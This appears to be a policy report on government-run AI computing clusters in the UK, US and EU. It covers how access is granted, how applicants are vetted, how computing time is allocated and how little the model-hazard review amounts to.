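# State-run AI computing clusters: access rules, oversight and the concentration of computing power

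## What a state AI cluster is and how its capacity reaches a user

Building and running modern AI systems takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, most of which private companies own. Since about 2023, several governments have paid for their own AI computers or bought time on others, and they lend or lease that capacity to university researchers, small firms and public agencies. In this report, a state cluster is a group of linked AI computers whose access rules a government sets, because it owns the machines, funds them or has bought the capacity.

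Governments usually justify state AI clusters by citing a shortage of computing power. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* refers to an "acute under-provision of specialised public compute" for research and development. But a government that hands out compute also decides who can do serious AI work, and on what terms. This raises three questions. What do access rules add to oversight, meaning the ability to know what people are training and to step in? Do they share out a scarce public resource fairly? And do state clusters spread computing power more widely, or leave it concentrated in the same few companies or in the state?

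### Chips, GPU-hours and FLOP

An AI cluster is built from AI chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), each of which does a very large number of simple calculations at once. A computer containing several of these chips is called a node, and a fast network joins many nodes into a cluster. Isambard-AI, the UK's most powerful supercomputer, has 5,448 chips in 1,362 nodes, four to a node, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. The network must be fast because chips training one model together constantly exchange results, and even a few thousand chips cannot work as one machine if the links between them are slow.

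Most programmes allocate time in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so a hundred chips running for ten hours use 1,000 GPU-hours. Isambard-AI in Bristol could supply about 48 million a year if every chip ran day and night. The amount of computing in a GPU-hour depends on the chip. Each node of Zenith, a newer machine at Cambridge, holds eight AMD chips, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. One of those chips does a different amount of arithmetic in an hour from one of Isambard-AI's Nvidia chips.

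Analysts who want a single total therefore convert everything to one standard chip, but the results need to be read with care. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Technopolis that British demand is 33–40 billion GPU-hours a year, counted in Nvidia H100 chips, and that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of it. These figures are inconsistent, because 15 per cent of 33 billion is roughly 5 billion, a hundred times what Isambard-AI could supply running continuously at full capacity. Either the total is far too high or the percentage measures something else, perhaps the habits of survey respondents, among whom users of national machines were probably over-represented.

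Arithmetic is measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition, on decimal numbers. Engineers also use "flops" to mean operations per second. The University of Bristol rates Isambard-AI at over 21 exaflops (21 billion billion operations per second) for AI work and around 200 petaflops, about a hundredth as much, for traditional scientific work. Much of the gap comes from precision. Physics simulations often need numbers with many digits, while AI training can use shorter, less precise numbers that the chips process far faster.

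A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially changes one, and its size is the total number of FLOP it takes. Running at the higher rating for thirty days, all of Isambard-AI would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (21 × 10¹⁸ operations a second for 2.6 million seconds). Real jobs fall well short of that because chips wait for data, nodes fail, and training often uses numbers with more bits than the rating assumes. The true total could easily be ten times lower. Running a finished model to get answers from it is called inference, and state clusters increasingly have to support that too.

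### Four ways to hold capacity

In the simplest arrangement, a public body owns and runs the machine itself. NASA, the US space agency, has done this for decades at its Ames Research Center in California, mainly for its own scientists and engineers. The newer civilian AI machines are rarely set up this way. Sunrise, a British machine for fusion research, comes fairly close. The energy department funds it and the UK Atomic Energy Authority, a public body, owns it, but ITPro reports that the University of Cambridge operates it.

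More often the state pays for a cluster and a university delivers and runs it. In the standard British case, Isambard-AI, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funded the machine, and the University of Bristol's supercomputing centre delivered it and operates it. The project went from concept to operation in under two years, compared with the typical three to five, partly because the centre housed the hardware in modular units. The machine opened to ordinary users in August 2025.

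A government can also pay for time on commercial machines instead of buying its own. The AI Research Resource (AIRR), the national programme to which Isambard-AI belongs, tried this in the summer of 2026. The UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) gave small and medium-sized firms one week in July to apply for credits, worth up to £400,000 a project, to spend with an approved cloud company. It aimed to pick around 20 projects, so the pilot comes to about £8 million at most. Sometimes companies contribute the resources instead. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) links researchers with private partners that include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, as Government Executive (2026) reports. Contributed resources cost the public less, but the companies can stop providing them.

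The European Union is taking an approach in between for its largest planned sites, which it calls AI gigafactories. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), a consortium that can include private companies sets up and operates the facility. The EU pays up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, or commits to buy access time worth the same amount. Member states must contribute at least as much, and the consortium covers the rest of the investment and all the running costs. Public bodies get access time in proportion to their contributions. If the EU pays its full 17 per cent and the states match it exactly, public bodies get 34 per cent of the time and the consortium keeps the rest. Only the public share would be a state cluster as defined above.

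### Who decides what

A chain of organisations connects the public budget to a running job, and each makes different decisions. The capacity owner, at the top, is the public body that pays for the capacity and sets the purposes it may serve. It need not hold legal title to the machines, as Sunrise shows. For AIRR, the capacity owner was DSIT until July 2026, when the government announced that it would divide the department's functions among other ministries (UK government, 2026). The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) has since taken over AIRR work, including the cloud pilot.

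The capacity owner can control access while others run the machines. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), which sought a site for its next supercomputer, made the future host responsible for running the site and keeping the service secure. The department would "retain responsibility for the access policy", and the programme's rules, not the host's, would govern how computing time is allocated.

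An allocator then decides which applicants receive time. For AIRR's open calls, this is mostly UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* directs applicants to three UKRI access routes, each a standing or periodic call with its own eligibility rules and award size. The university does not choose who receives this share of its machine's time.

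Sovereign AI, a £500 million government-backed fund that invests in start-ups, also allocates capacity on Isambard-AI, giving its portfolio companies dedicated access. UKRI, a research funder, and Sovereign AI, a venture fund, therefore allocate time on the same chips with quite different ideas of a good project. In the cloud pilot, BIST chooses the winners and notifies them after scoring, and the Hartree Centre, a public computing laboratory, gives them their credits and helps them get started.

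The operator runs the machines and enforces the terms of use. At Cambridge, for example, a new Zenith user receives an invitation to a project, logs in to a separate entry computer, and requests chips through Slurm, the scheduling software that decides which waiting job runs next and on which nodes. The user chooses the code and the data, within the limits of the award. The government that paid for the chips is three steps away from the job, and it learns about the job mainly from the application form and what the operator passes back.

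A gigafactory consortium would have more freedom than a British university. The public side decides only how to use its own share of the computing time. The governing board of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and participating countries fund supercomputers together, decides on the EU's part of that share. The consortium manages the rest, but it needs prior approval from a committee of public funders for some decisions, including a change of ultimate control and any access deal with a non-EU organisation that might raise security concerns.

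### From scientific supercomputers to AI programmes

Governments were sharing out computer time long before the AI boom. In the mid-1980s the US National Science Foundation (NSF) set up supercomputing centres at several universities so that scientists elsewhere could apply to use them. In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's EPCC has run national machines for decades. It is now the UK National Supercomputing Centre and expects its next national service to start in the first quarter of 2028 (EPCC, 2026). The AI programmes inherited much from these earlier services, including the application forms, the awards of machine time and the university operators. The purpose has changed more, as start-ups now apply alongside physicists and ministers expect the programmes to produce economic growth.

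In the United States, NAIRR builds quite directly on the supercomputing centres of the 1980s. NSF launched it in January 2024 as a pilot due to expire in January 2026, and is now making it permanent. On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center, one of the 1980s centres, announced that it would lead a NAIRR operations centre together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is $35 million over five years (Bruch 2026). That is $7 million a year, which is not enough to buy a large cluster and is not meant for that purpose. NAIRR is more a shared point of access to many machines than a machine itself. According to NSF, the operations centre coordinates the organisations that supply resources, runs the national portal and trains users.

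NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists 13 partner agencies and 28 private contributors, and counts more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students since 2024. By the time the operations centre launched, NAIRR had passed 800 research projects. These totals don't show how much computing anyone received, and a project can be a large training run or a classroom exercise.

The EU began with its existing supercomputers. In 2024 it introduced AI factories, which combine an AI-capable EuroHPC supercomputer with support for the start-ups and researchers who use it. EuroHPC had selected 19 of them by October 2025. The Council of the European Union expects even the most advanced AI factories to develop "mainly middle-range AI models". To go beyond that range, the European Commission proposed gigafactories in April 2025, and the Council adopted a regulation creating their legal basis in January 2026. Each gigafactory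 should have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factory. The regulation also sets the EU's contribution to EuroHPC at up to €4.1 billion, which must also cover quantum computing and ordinary supercomputers.

STFC, the research council behind the Hartree Centre, cites an independent review of British computing needs from March 2023 among the origins of AIRR's design. AIRR's first machine, Dawn at Cambridge, arrived in November 2023 with about 1,000 Intel chips. A first phase of Isambard-AI, with 168 chips, followed in June 2024, according to ARCHER2 (2025), the current national supercomputing service. The full machine opened in July 2025, and the UK government then declared AIRR fully operational. Accounts of the initial cost range from £250 million to £300 million. A further £1 billion is meant to expand the programme twentyfold by 2030, as UKRI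 set out in the national compute roadmap.

Official documents from 2026 differ on which machines make up AIRR. DSIT's call for a host site, updated at the end of July, lists Isambard-AI and Dawn, with Zenith as extra capacity at Cambridge. But Cambridge University Hospitals' *Trust welcomes enhanced AI power to benefit healthcare* states that Zenith replaces Dawn, and that Dawn had supported over 350 projects. The UK government's *AI Research Resource*, the programme's main public page, now offers only Isambard-AI and Zenith, as does UKRI's entry-level call, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Most likely, Zenith is taking over from Dawn during the second half of 2026. Zenith officially launched before it could take ordinary work, and in August the University of Cambridge was still running it as an invitation-only early service.

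Public machines also age quickly. Isambard-AI was the eleventh most powerful supercomputer in the world in November 2025 and the fifteenth a year later, while Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. Use, meanwhile, has grown. Salmon reports that London Economics, the consultancy that evaluated AIRR for the government, counted 414 projects from 43 universities. It found that capacity had been sufficient during the period it studied, but that newer allocations, especially those through Sovereign AI, were already beginning to strain it. Zenith, which multiplies Cambridge's supercomputing power by six, should relieve some of that strain. The first phase of the next big addition, a £750 million system designed largely for inference, will not open until early 2028.

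## Who may apply and how applicants are checked

Researchers and firms apply for time on AIRR through a website, the AIRRPortal. Before any job runs, UKRI, BIST and the university that operates the machine mainly check who the applicants are, where they work and who is paying for the rest of the project. They ask much less about the model an applicant wants to train.

### One application, step by step

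A small British company that wants to train a model on Isambard-AI can apply through Rapid Access, UKRI's route for small and medium-sized firms. *AIRRPORT* (Alam, 2026), a talk on the software behind the portal, divides the process into application, assessment, award, access and accounting.

UKRI opens the call and supplies the forms. The company's project lead logs in and uploads two documents. Assessors score only the first, which makes the case for the project. The second covers the organisation, its costs, the subsidies it has already received and its compliance details. The login is a fairly weak check of identity. University staff can use their university account, but anyone else registers an email address and enters a code sent to it, as UKRI's *AIRR Portal* explains. In November 2025 UKRI preferred a work address but did not require one. For Gateway, its entry-level route, it now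 requires official addresses that identify each team member by name, and it rules out Gmail.

A member of a joint UKRI and BIST team then gives the application what UKRI calls a "light touch review". The reviewer checks whether the project is in scope, whether AIRR would add value to it, and whether anyone has raised concerns about the compliance information. According to Alam, UKRI checks compliance and BIST gives a separate approval that auditors can inspect later. The operator also does its own reviews. UKRI aims to review Rapid Access applications every week and to give successful firms access within two weeks of applying. A year earlier, it aimed for monthly reviews and access within two months.

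If the company's application succeeds, UKRI sends an offer letter with its conditions and any subsidy notice. The lead fills in an equality monitoring form, receives a link to the project, and accepts UKRI's conditions by logging in.

The lead then invites colleagues, who must each accept. When they first request access, they also click to accept Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Access Terms*, which bind their employer as well. The company has now agreed to both UKRI's conditions and the university's. In an early description of the system, STFC (2024) defined an authorised user as someone approved by the department, UKRI, STFC itself or Bristol. In practice the project lead does some of the approving by choosing whom to invite. The *Access Terms* limit the choice to employees of organisations named on the award, and in *Manage users* the centre tells leads to send invitations to institutional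 addresses.

The operator logs running jobs, UKRI follows each project's usage through the portal, and BIST can demand an audit. A company that runs out of time has to go back to the allocator. According to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Applying for Access*, the operator may not extend an award or move its end date. The exception is a small share that the University of Bristol allocates to its own academic staff.

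Alam reports that the portal took on about 900 projects and 2,000 users between July 2025 and late February 2026, or nearly thirty projects a week. Users seem content with the process. Salmon reports that the vast majority of those London Economics surveyed thought the benefits of AIRR outweighed the time and resources it took to get access. It would be hard to investigate each applicant in depth at this pace.

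Larger awards get more scrutiny. In 2026 UKRI replaced the light-touch review with peer review for AI Open Access, which offered the largest awards of the three routes below.

| Route | Who may apply | Award | Who assesses | Criterion on compliance or ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK-based researchers in universities, firms and other organisations | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months | UKRI and BIST staff | None |
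| Rapid Access | UK-registered micro, small and medium-sized businesses | 20,000 GPU-hours over three months | UKRI and BIST staff | Concerns about compliance information |
| AI Open Access (closed July 2026) | UK-based researchers and AI developers in universities, firms and the public sector | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours over six or twelve months | Other applicants, with the final decision left to UKRI and BIST | Ethical or responsible research |

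### Legal status, residence and subsidy law

AIRR is open to organisations, not private individuals. A project lead needs a contract with an eligible organisation, and the contract must outlast the project. For AI Open Access, a "substantial relationship" with the organisation could replace the contract, and an academic lead must be a lecturer or equivalent. A company applying for Rapid Access must have a number from Companies House, the UK's company register. The number shows that the company is registered in the UK but not who owns it, so a British subsidiary of a foreign company could meet the requirement, although the compliance form may reveal its ownership.

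Small firms could seek a large award from AI Open Access or Sovereign AI, but under the guidance in *AI open access call* they could not submit the same proposal to both.

Free computing time can count as a subsidy to a business, so firms must also satisfy the Subsidy Control Act 2022. UKRI applies the Act by capping the value of the compute as a share of the project's total eligible costs. For a micro or small firm, the cap is 70 per cent for feasibility studies and industrial research, and 45 per cent for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product. The caps for medium-sized firms are ten percentage points lower. Gateway also has caps for large companies, at 50 and 25 per cent.

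A small firm that wants £45,000 worth of compute for experimental development needs a project costing at least £100,000, and must find the other £55,000 itself. If the same work counted as industrial research, the firm would need only about £19,000 of its own. Universities do not have to state their costs. They and other research organisations are also the only applicants who can use AIRR for fundamental research. Because the subsidy rules require firms to fund part of the project themselves, a start-up with a good idea but no money will struggle to qualify, even though the compute is free.

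### Export controls, nationality and research security

The Isambard-AI terms make the user's organisation "wholly responsible" for complying with UK and US export controls and with the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets the British government block acquisitions on security grounds. American law matters partly because the machine runs on American chips. Bristol does not ban access from abroad but warns that export rules are especially important for users abroad.

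It also warns that special regulations control use by nationals of certain countries. The terms refer to the UK Sanctions List, US export controls and the Wassenaar Arrangement (an agreement among exporting states on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses), but do not name the countries. A project lead who wants to invite a foreign colleague has to work out or ask how these rules apply.

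Research security is a wider concern than export control, because a collaborator could pass sensitive knowledge to a hostile state without breaking any export law. UKRI expects AIRR projects to follow its Trusted Research and Innovation principles, which call for due diligence on partners. As an example of the approach, UKRI (2022) recommended a general questionnaire to research institutions. Institutions could ask only some of the questions, or add their own, depending on the partner, the project's value and its risks. UKRI also offered a simplified version for research-intensive universities in developed countries.

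Applicants to Isambard-AI must declare where their data will come from and go to, and they may exchange data only with locations that Bristol or UKRI has approved. Government work may be classified no higher than OFFICIAL, the lowest tier, and more sensitive material within that tier is allowed only if users add the necessary controls themselves.

Bristol relies on applicants to answer all this truthfully. Under the terms, they "warrant" that their due diligence answers are accurate, so a false answer breaks the contract. The warranty takes little effort to administer and gives the university clear grounds to act against someone who lied, including by suspending access. But it doesn't help the university detect false answers, so Bristol may never find out that an applicant has hidden a foreign partner.

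The university takes the same approach to AI law, requiring users to comply with the EU's AI Act where it is relevant and with any British laws on AI. Bristol will try to give them the technical information they need, but it accepts no responsibility for whether their work is lawful. Users must also cover the cost of third-party claims arising from what they do, while Bristol limits its own liability to £1,000 in most cases. These terms are sensible for a university that hosts thousands of strangers, but they provide weak oversight because they excuse the organisation closest to the machine from judging whether a project is legal.

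### Commercial use of Isambard-AI

The terms for Isambard-AI also seem to forbid the work that Rapid Access is meant to support. Users agree to share their useful results with the public, and they agree not to put the machine to "any commercial use" or do research for "private or commercial consumption or gain". But Rapid Access, which UKRI offers on both Isambard-AI and Zenith, supports firms developing AI products before launch. Sovereign AI's start-ups also use Isambard-AI.

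The ban dates from the grant that paid for the machine. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Schedule 1* reproduces part of the grant, which lists "No commercial use" among its fundamental assumptions. The stated purposes include AI safety research and computing for universities, non-profit research organisations and public bodies, but they don't mention companies. The grant began in October 2023, according to Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Schedule 4*, and it refers to the government's Frontier Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute. By February 2026 the government's purpose had widened. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for DSIT in the House of Lords, described AIRR as free for start-ups and small firms as well as scientists and public bodies (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

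UKRI does not mention the ban in its Rapid Access call, and Bristol does not define commercial use in its terms. Both probably treat development before launch as research. UKRI limits firms to feasibility studies, industrial research and experimental development, so a company could train and test a product on Isambard-AI but could not serve paying customers from it. The grant terms also let users keep the intellectual property they create unless they agree otherwise. This reading would reconcile company access with the ban on commercial use, but it fits badly with the promise about private gain, because any start-up building a product hopes to profit from it.

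Bristol may instead have made separate agreements with some users. It normally requires each project to have a UKRI grant award but can waive this in writing, which would suit Sovereign AI's companies. The waiver may not allow commercial use, though, because a different clause bans that and has no exception.

Bristol also appears to have revised the terms. In April 2026 they came with four schedules, including the grant terms and the project description. By August the site menu beside Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *End User License Terms* listed only two, on data processing and software licences. If Bristol has dropped the grant schedules, it has probably removed much of the conflict, but the menu does not show whether the ban itself remains. In any case, practice already differed from the terms. Around two-fifths of AIRR users told London Economics that access had led to new innovations,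 products or services, Salmon reports.

### Eligibility in the United States and the EU

NAIRR's pilot was open to US-based researchers and educators at universities, non-profits and public bodies, and to small firms with federal grants. ACCESS, an older NSF programme that allocates time on many research computers, admits a wider range of companies. Any US commercial organisation can lead a project if it is willing to publish the work in an open scientific forum. ACCESS does not support proprietary or confidential work. The Isambard-AI terms use nearly the same wording, and such a rule would exclude many of the start-ups that Rapid Access was set up to attract.

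An ACCESS project lead must be in the United States and be at least a graduate student. Colleagues abroad can join, but the US-based lead must have a substantive role and may not act as a proxy for a foreign researcher. ACCESS tightened its rules after an NSF notice of 10 July 2025. Retired, self-employed and otherwise unaffiliated people are no longer eligible, and everyone on a project now needs an email address that matches their organisation. A single mismatch blocks all new requests from the project, including requests for more time.

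The same changes restricted users' foreign ties. Users must not have links to state sponsors of terrorism, to organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List for export controls, or to names on three further lists that stem from a 2021 executive order and two defence laws. ACCESS said it was closing existing accounts that broke these rules. These rules are more specific than Bristol's general warning about nationality, since a project lead can look up a name on a list. But the lead is still responsible for checking, much as in Britain.

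The EU is less restrictive about nationality and residence. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* describe two kinds of call for AI factories, one for industry alone and one for science and collaborative EU projects, which companies can also join. Applicants for the EU's share of supercomputers acquired before 2020 can come from outside the Union, including from Britain, Israel, Türkiye, Ukraine and Tunisia. A British start-up could therefore be eligible for these machines, while a French one would need a British company to use Rapid Access.

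The Council of the European Union has included foreign control in its rules for the planned gigafactories. The EU's share of computing time is for users who reside, are established or are located in a member state or a country associated with certain EU programmes. A German subsidiary of an American company appears to qualify, but the regulation also provides for agreements with non-EU countries that would specify access for companies controlled from those countries, wherever they are established. The owner's country may therefore matter as well as the user's location, though the regulation does not explicitly require such an agreement before a foreign-controlled firm can have access.

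The rules are stricter for those who run the sites. The organisation that represents a gigafactory consortium must be headquartered in the EU and controlled by people or companies established there. Each site's hosting agreement will set the conditions for non-EU users, and those conditions must follow the same security restrictions that apply to consortium members. Until EuroHPC concludes those agreements, a foreign-owned firm cannot know exactly which conditions will apply to it.

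### Checks on the model itself

These checks can catch a false affiliation, a partner on a sanctions list, a firm too large for its access route or a company that has used up its subsidy allowance. They give the allocator much less information about what a finished model could do. For example, a model that helps design proteins and one that helps design toxins might come from the same university, with the same data locations and the same partners, none of them on a sanctions list.

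ACCESS judges proposals on their methods, their research plan, how efficiently they use the machines and how well they fit any supporting grant. None of these four criteria concerns a model's hazards, and for the smallest awards an abstract is enough. UKRI's Gateway reviewers look at novelty, expected outputs and fit with government policy. In its earlier Innovator route, UKRI held back most of a newcomer's award until the project had shown that its work was technically feasible and could scale up, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours. An operator could in principle use the same staged release to withhold computing time until a developer had tested a model for dangerous abilities.

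AI Open Access came closest to a safety assessment. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* required applicants to describe "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations" and how they would manage them, and reviewers scored the answer. Reviewers could therefore object to a dangerous project, which mattered because one of the call's priority areas was engineering biology, where a capable model could help with harmful work as well as useful work. But the criterion did not require any test of the model, and a good answer could have dealt with privacy or bias instead. The reviewers, who each had up to five proposals to read, were other applicants, so their knowledge of AI hazards will have varied widely.

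Bristol's own duties do not fill the gap. The grant terms recognise that AI supercomputers raise ethical and legal challenges, and they make Bristol and its funder jointly responsible for bringing ethical issues in "the Project" to the relevant authority. But they define the Project as building the machine, running it and managing access, and expressly exclude users' own research. The terms of use ban malicious software and illegal or immoral purposes, which covers someone who openly intends harm but not someone with a respectable purpose whose model turns out to be dangerous. The machine's founding purposes include AI safety, but only as a subject for research.

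Small projects could reasonably be exempt from safety review. A Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours equals less than two hours of Isambard-AI's full capacity, and reviewing every such project would take more staff time than most of them warrant. The largest AI Open Access award, 1.4 million GPU-hours, equals nearly eleven days of full capacity, and a review would cost little compared with the value of that compute. Size is an imperfect guide, since adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training one from scratch, but starting with the largest projects would still be better than reviewing all or none. Know-your-customer proposals for commercial cloud companies raise a similar question about how much a provider should learn about a client's work.

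This problem may be most serious in the EU. The gigafactory regulation lets EuroHPC hold an EU-wide competition for European projects that build open frontier models and give the winners free computing time on AI factories and gigafactories. The winners must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. Under the regulation, projects can win without a safety assessment, although the AI Act may place separate duties on their developers. If a winner releases a model for anyone to download and it later proves dangerous, EuroHPC can stop the computing time but cannot recall the copies.

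## How computing time is divided among approved users

A project that passes these checks receives a budget of computing time but no reserved slots. The allocator sets the budget once, when it makes the award, and the scheduler then continuously determines whose jobs run. A large budget does not guarantee quick access. A team with a million GPU-hours may wait a long time for enough chips to come free at once, while a team with a tiny award can run small jobs on the few chips that are free in the meantime.

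The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) deducts computing time on Isambard-AI from each project's budget in node-hours. According to BriCS's *Accounting*, one node-hour equals four GPU-hours because each node holds four chips, so an award of 10,000 GPU-hours appears as 2,500 node-hours. A job starts only if the project has enough node-hours left to run it to the end. Any member can use the whole budget, and the project lead can stop a member from using it only by removing them from the project. Unused node-hours expire when the project ends.

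Users can also lock themselves out by accident. While a job waits or runs, Slurm reserves credit for the full time requested, and it charges for the time used only after the job ends. BriCS's *Slurm*, a guide for more advanced users, warns that a large batch of jobs with generous time limits can reserve all of a project's credit before the project has spent it.

### How allocators set the budget

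Allocators mostly decide small awards quickly, with little review, and take longer over large ones. In the United States, this is explicit policy at ACCESS, which applies the same criteria to every request but examines bigger requests more closely. The table below compares AIRR's three routes with EuroHPC's three modes for industry. The AIRR figures come from UKRI and *AI open access call*. Most of the EuroHPC figures come from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers*, a set of slides from late 2025 by IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre.

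| Route | GPU-hours per project | Period of use | Chips the largest award keeps busy nonstop | Target time | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | 5 | About a month from application to access | Staff review, then partial lottery |
| AIRR Rapid Access | 20,000 | 3 months | 9 | At most two weeks from application to access | Staff review |
| AIRR AI Open Access (closed July 2026) | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 160 over a year | At least five weeks from deadline to start | Review by other applicants, then partial lottery |
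| EuroHPC Playground | 5,000 | Up to 3 months | 2 | 2 working days | First come, first served |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 | Up to 3 months | 23 | 4 working days | First come, first served |
| EuroHPC Large Scale | 50,000 to 2.4 million | 3, 6 or 12 months | 270 over a year | 10 working days from cut-off | Expert panel |

These times are targets, not measured waits. The GPU-hours are not strictly comparable, because EuroHPC's fleet includes older Nvidia A100 chips in Italy's Leonardo and AMD chips in Finland's LUMI. The fourth column still gives a sense of scale: a Gateway award is enough to run little more than one node for three months, and even the largest AI Open Access award, spread over a year, uses about 3 per cent of Isambard-AI.

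EuroHPC's two smaller access modes come closest to first-come, first-served allocation. Under EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), staff take applications in the order they arrive and check only that the applicant is eligible and the work is technically feasible. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers larger awards on the same basis to firms that already know how to use a supercomputer.

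First come, first served is a good rule while a machine has spare capacity, but it helps little once the machine is full. *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, a copy of the Large Scale call in the commercial database Granted, includes a notice that two of the most powerful machines, MareNostrum 5 in Spain and the GPU part of LUMI, had no room for new allocations because of "exceptionally high demand".

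The 2.4 million ceiling may be out of date, since the same copy lists a maximum of 4,644,864 GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5 and a limit of 339,000 a month. At that rate the largest award would take almost fourteen months to use, but awards last at most twelve, so a project could use only about 4.1 million. The table keeps the 2.4 million figure because the copy comes from a third party and its arithmetic is wrong.

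#### Review by experts and by rivals

A panel of experts judges each Large Scale proposal on innovation and impact. EuroHPC JU sets two deadlines a month, so a firm that just misses one should still get an answer within about a month.

Researchers using the traditional modes wait much longer. For 2026, IT4Innovations lists two deadlines for Regular Access, 30 March and 4 September, with decisions up to four months later. A physicist who missed the March deadline by a day might not hear until January 2027. For Extreme Scale, the largest mode, missing the May deadline could mean waiting until the following April. Both kinds of mode use expert review, so review alone cannot explain the difference. EuroHPC has chosen to give industry frequent deadlines and short reviews. Scientists doing AI work are in between. They have a deadline roughly every two months and, according to EuroHPC JU, get access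 within a month of it.

AI Open Access applicants had three to four weeks to review one another's proposals, a method known as distributed peer review. *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* told them to rate each proposal from one to five stars, advised at least 250 words of comment, and banned the use of generative AI to write the reviews. UKRI automatically rejected the proposal of any applicant who missed the reviewing deadline.

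Applicants who review each other's proposals could mark their rivals down. UKRI therefore splits them into pools, each with its own budget of GPU-hours, and has them review only proposals from other pools, so giving a proposal one star frees no hours for the reviewer. *AIRR access* (2025), UKRI's guidance for the earlier Innovator route, also lets UKRI drop the application of someone whose reviews are consistently poor, for instance because they do not justify the scores. These measures deal with direct rivalry rather well but do less about shared taste, since reviewers can honestly prefer the methods of their own field.

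Distributed review was used elsewhere before it was applied to computing. UKRI (2025) cites positive results at the European Southern Observatory, which allocates telescope time, and at the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder. Telescope time is much like computing time because both are in fixed supply and any unused time is lost.

#### Partial lotteries

After the reviews, UKRI sorts AI Open Access proposals into three tiers. The top tier gets time first, with a lottery if there isn't enough for everyone in it. Staff may then award time to middle-tier proposals until the budget runs out. The call offered about 8 million GPU-hours, roughly a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. That is enough for 160 of the smallest awards but fewer than six of the largest, so one or two large awards would noticeably reduce the number of proposals that receive time.

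UKRI runs a similar draw for Gateway every fortnight, except that its own staff sort the applications and applicants who have never used AIRR get priority in the top tier. The time available each fortnight depends on how busy the machines are and how many Gateway projects are already running. Applicants who are not selected have to apply again to enter a later draw.

The argument for a partial lottery is that reviewers can usually tell a strong proposal from a weak one but cannot reliably rank two good ones. If the difference between 4.2 and 4.3 stars is mostly noise, a draw avoids treating it as a difference in quality. The argument against is that a draw ignores any real information in the finer scores, which matters more when the award is 1.4 million GPU-hours than when it is 10,000.

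#### Reserved shares and political priorities

Some allocators divide a machine's computing time between types of use before anyone applies. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy*, a presentation from June 2025, industrial AI may take up to 30 per cent of EuroHPC's share of access time, and AI for science up to another 25 per cent.

The 30 per cent ceiling applies to EuroHPC's share of each machine's time. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, an older page, puts that share at 35 per cent on smaller systems and up to 50 per cent on larger ones. On those figures, industrial AI could take at most 10.5 per cent of a smaller machine's total time and 15 per cent of a larger one's. Scientists can be sure that start-ups will not exceed the ceiling, but start-ups have no guarantee of getting any time. Sovereign AI's dedicated access to Isambard-AI, by contrast, reserves capacity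 for its companies.

Within these shares, firms with certain awards from the EIC Accelerator, an EU programme that funds start-ups, are approved without further evaluation and take priority over other applicants. EU-funded research projects get the same treatment in the science mode. This avoids a second review of work that experts have already judged, but also means that a firm's success with one European funder leads to success with another.

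A project can receive time without entering a call. In EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024), the board endorsed giving access time in 2025 and 2026 to Destination Earth, an EU project to build detailed simulations of the planet, as "strategic for the Union". EuroHPC JU's *Documents* records that the board did so again in October 2026 for the following two years.

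British ministers influence who gets computing time mostly through the calls for proposals. The government's AI for Science strategy set the priority areas for AI Open Access, including fusion energy and quantum technology, and reviewers scored proposals on how well they fitted these areas. The government also has a more direct power, as UKRI and BIST may pause a project's access to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements", with as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling.

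### How the scheduler orders waiting jobs

Once a project has its budget, it competes with every other project for the chips. Slurm can give each waiting job a priority score by adding up several factors, each multiplied by a weight that the operator chooses. Typical factors are how long the job has waited, how many nodes it needs and how much its project has run lately. The last of these is the fair-share factor. Slurm's classic formula for it is:

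F = 2^(−U/S)

Here U is the project's share of the cluster's recent use, and S is the share it is entitled to. F is 1 for a project that has used nothing and falls towards 0 as use grows.

If two projects are each entitled to a tenth of the machine (S = 0.10), one that has recently accounted for 20 per cent of all use gets a factor of 2^(−2), or 0.25, while one that has accounted for 5 per cent gets 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71. A project that has used exactly its share gets 0.5 whatever its size, so the formula penalises projects for exceeding their entitlement rather than for being large.

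The effect of this depends on the weights, so two clusters can use the same formula and treat the same users quite differently. Suppose the operator gives fair-share a weight of 2,000 and waiting time a weight of 1,000, and a job earns the full score for waiting after seven days. The heavy user's job gets 500 points for fair-share and the light user's gets 1,414. If the jobs are otherwise alike, the heavy user's has to wait nearly six and a half days longer to reach the same priority. If the operator doubles the weight on waiting, that falls to just over three days.

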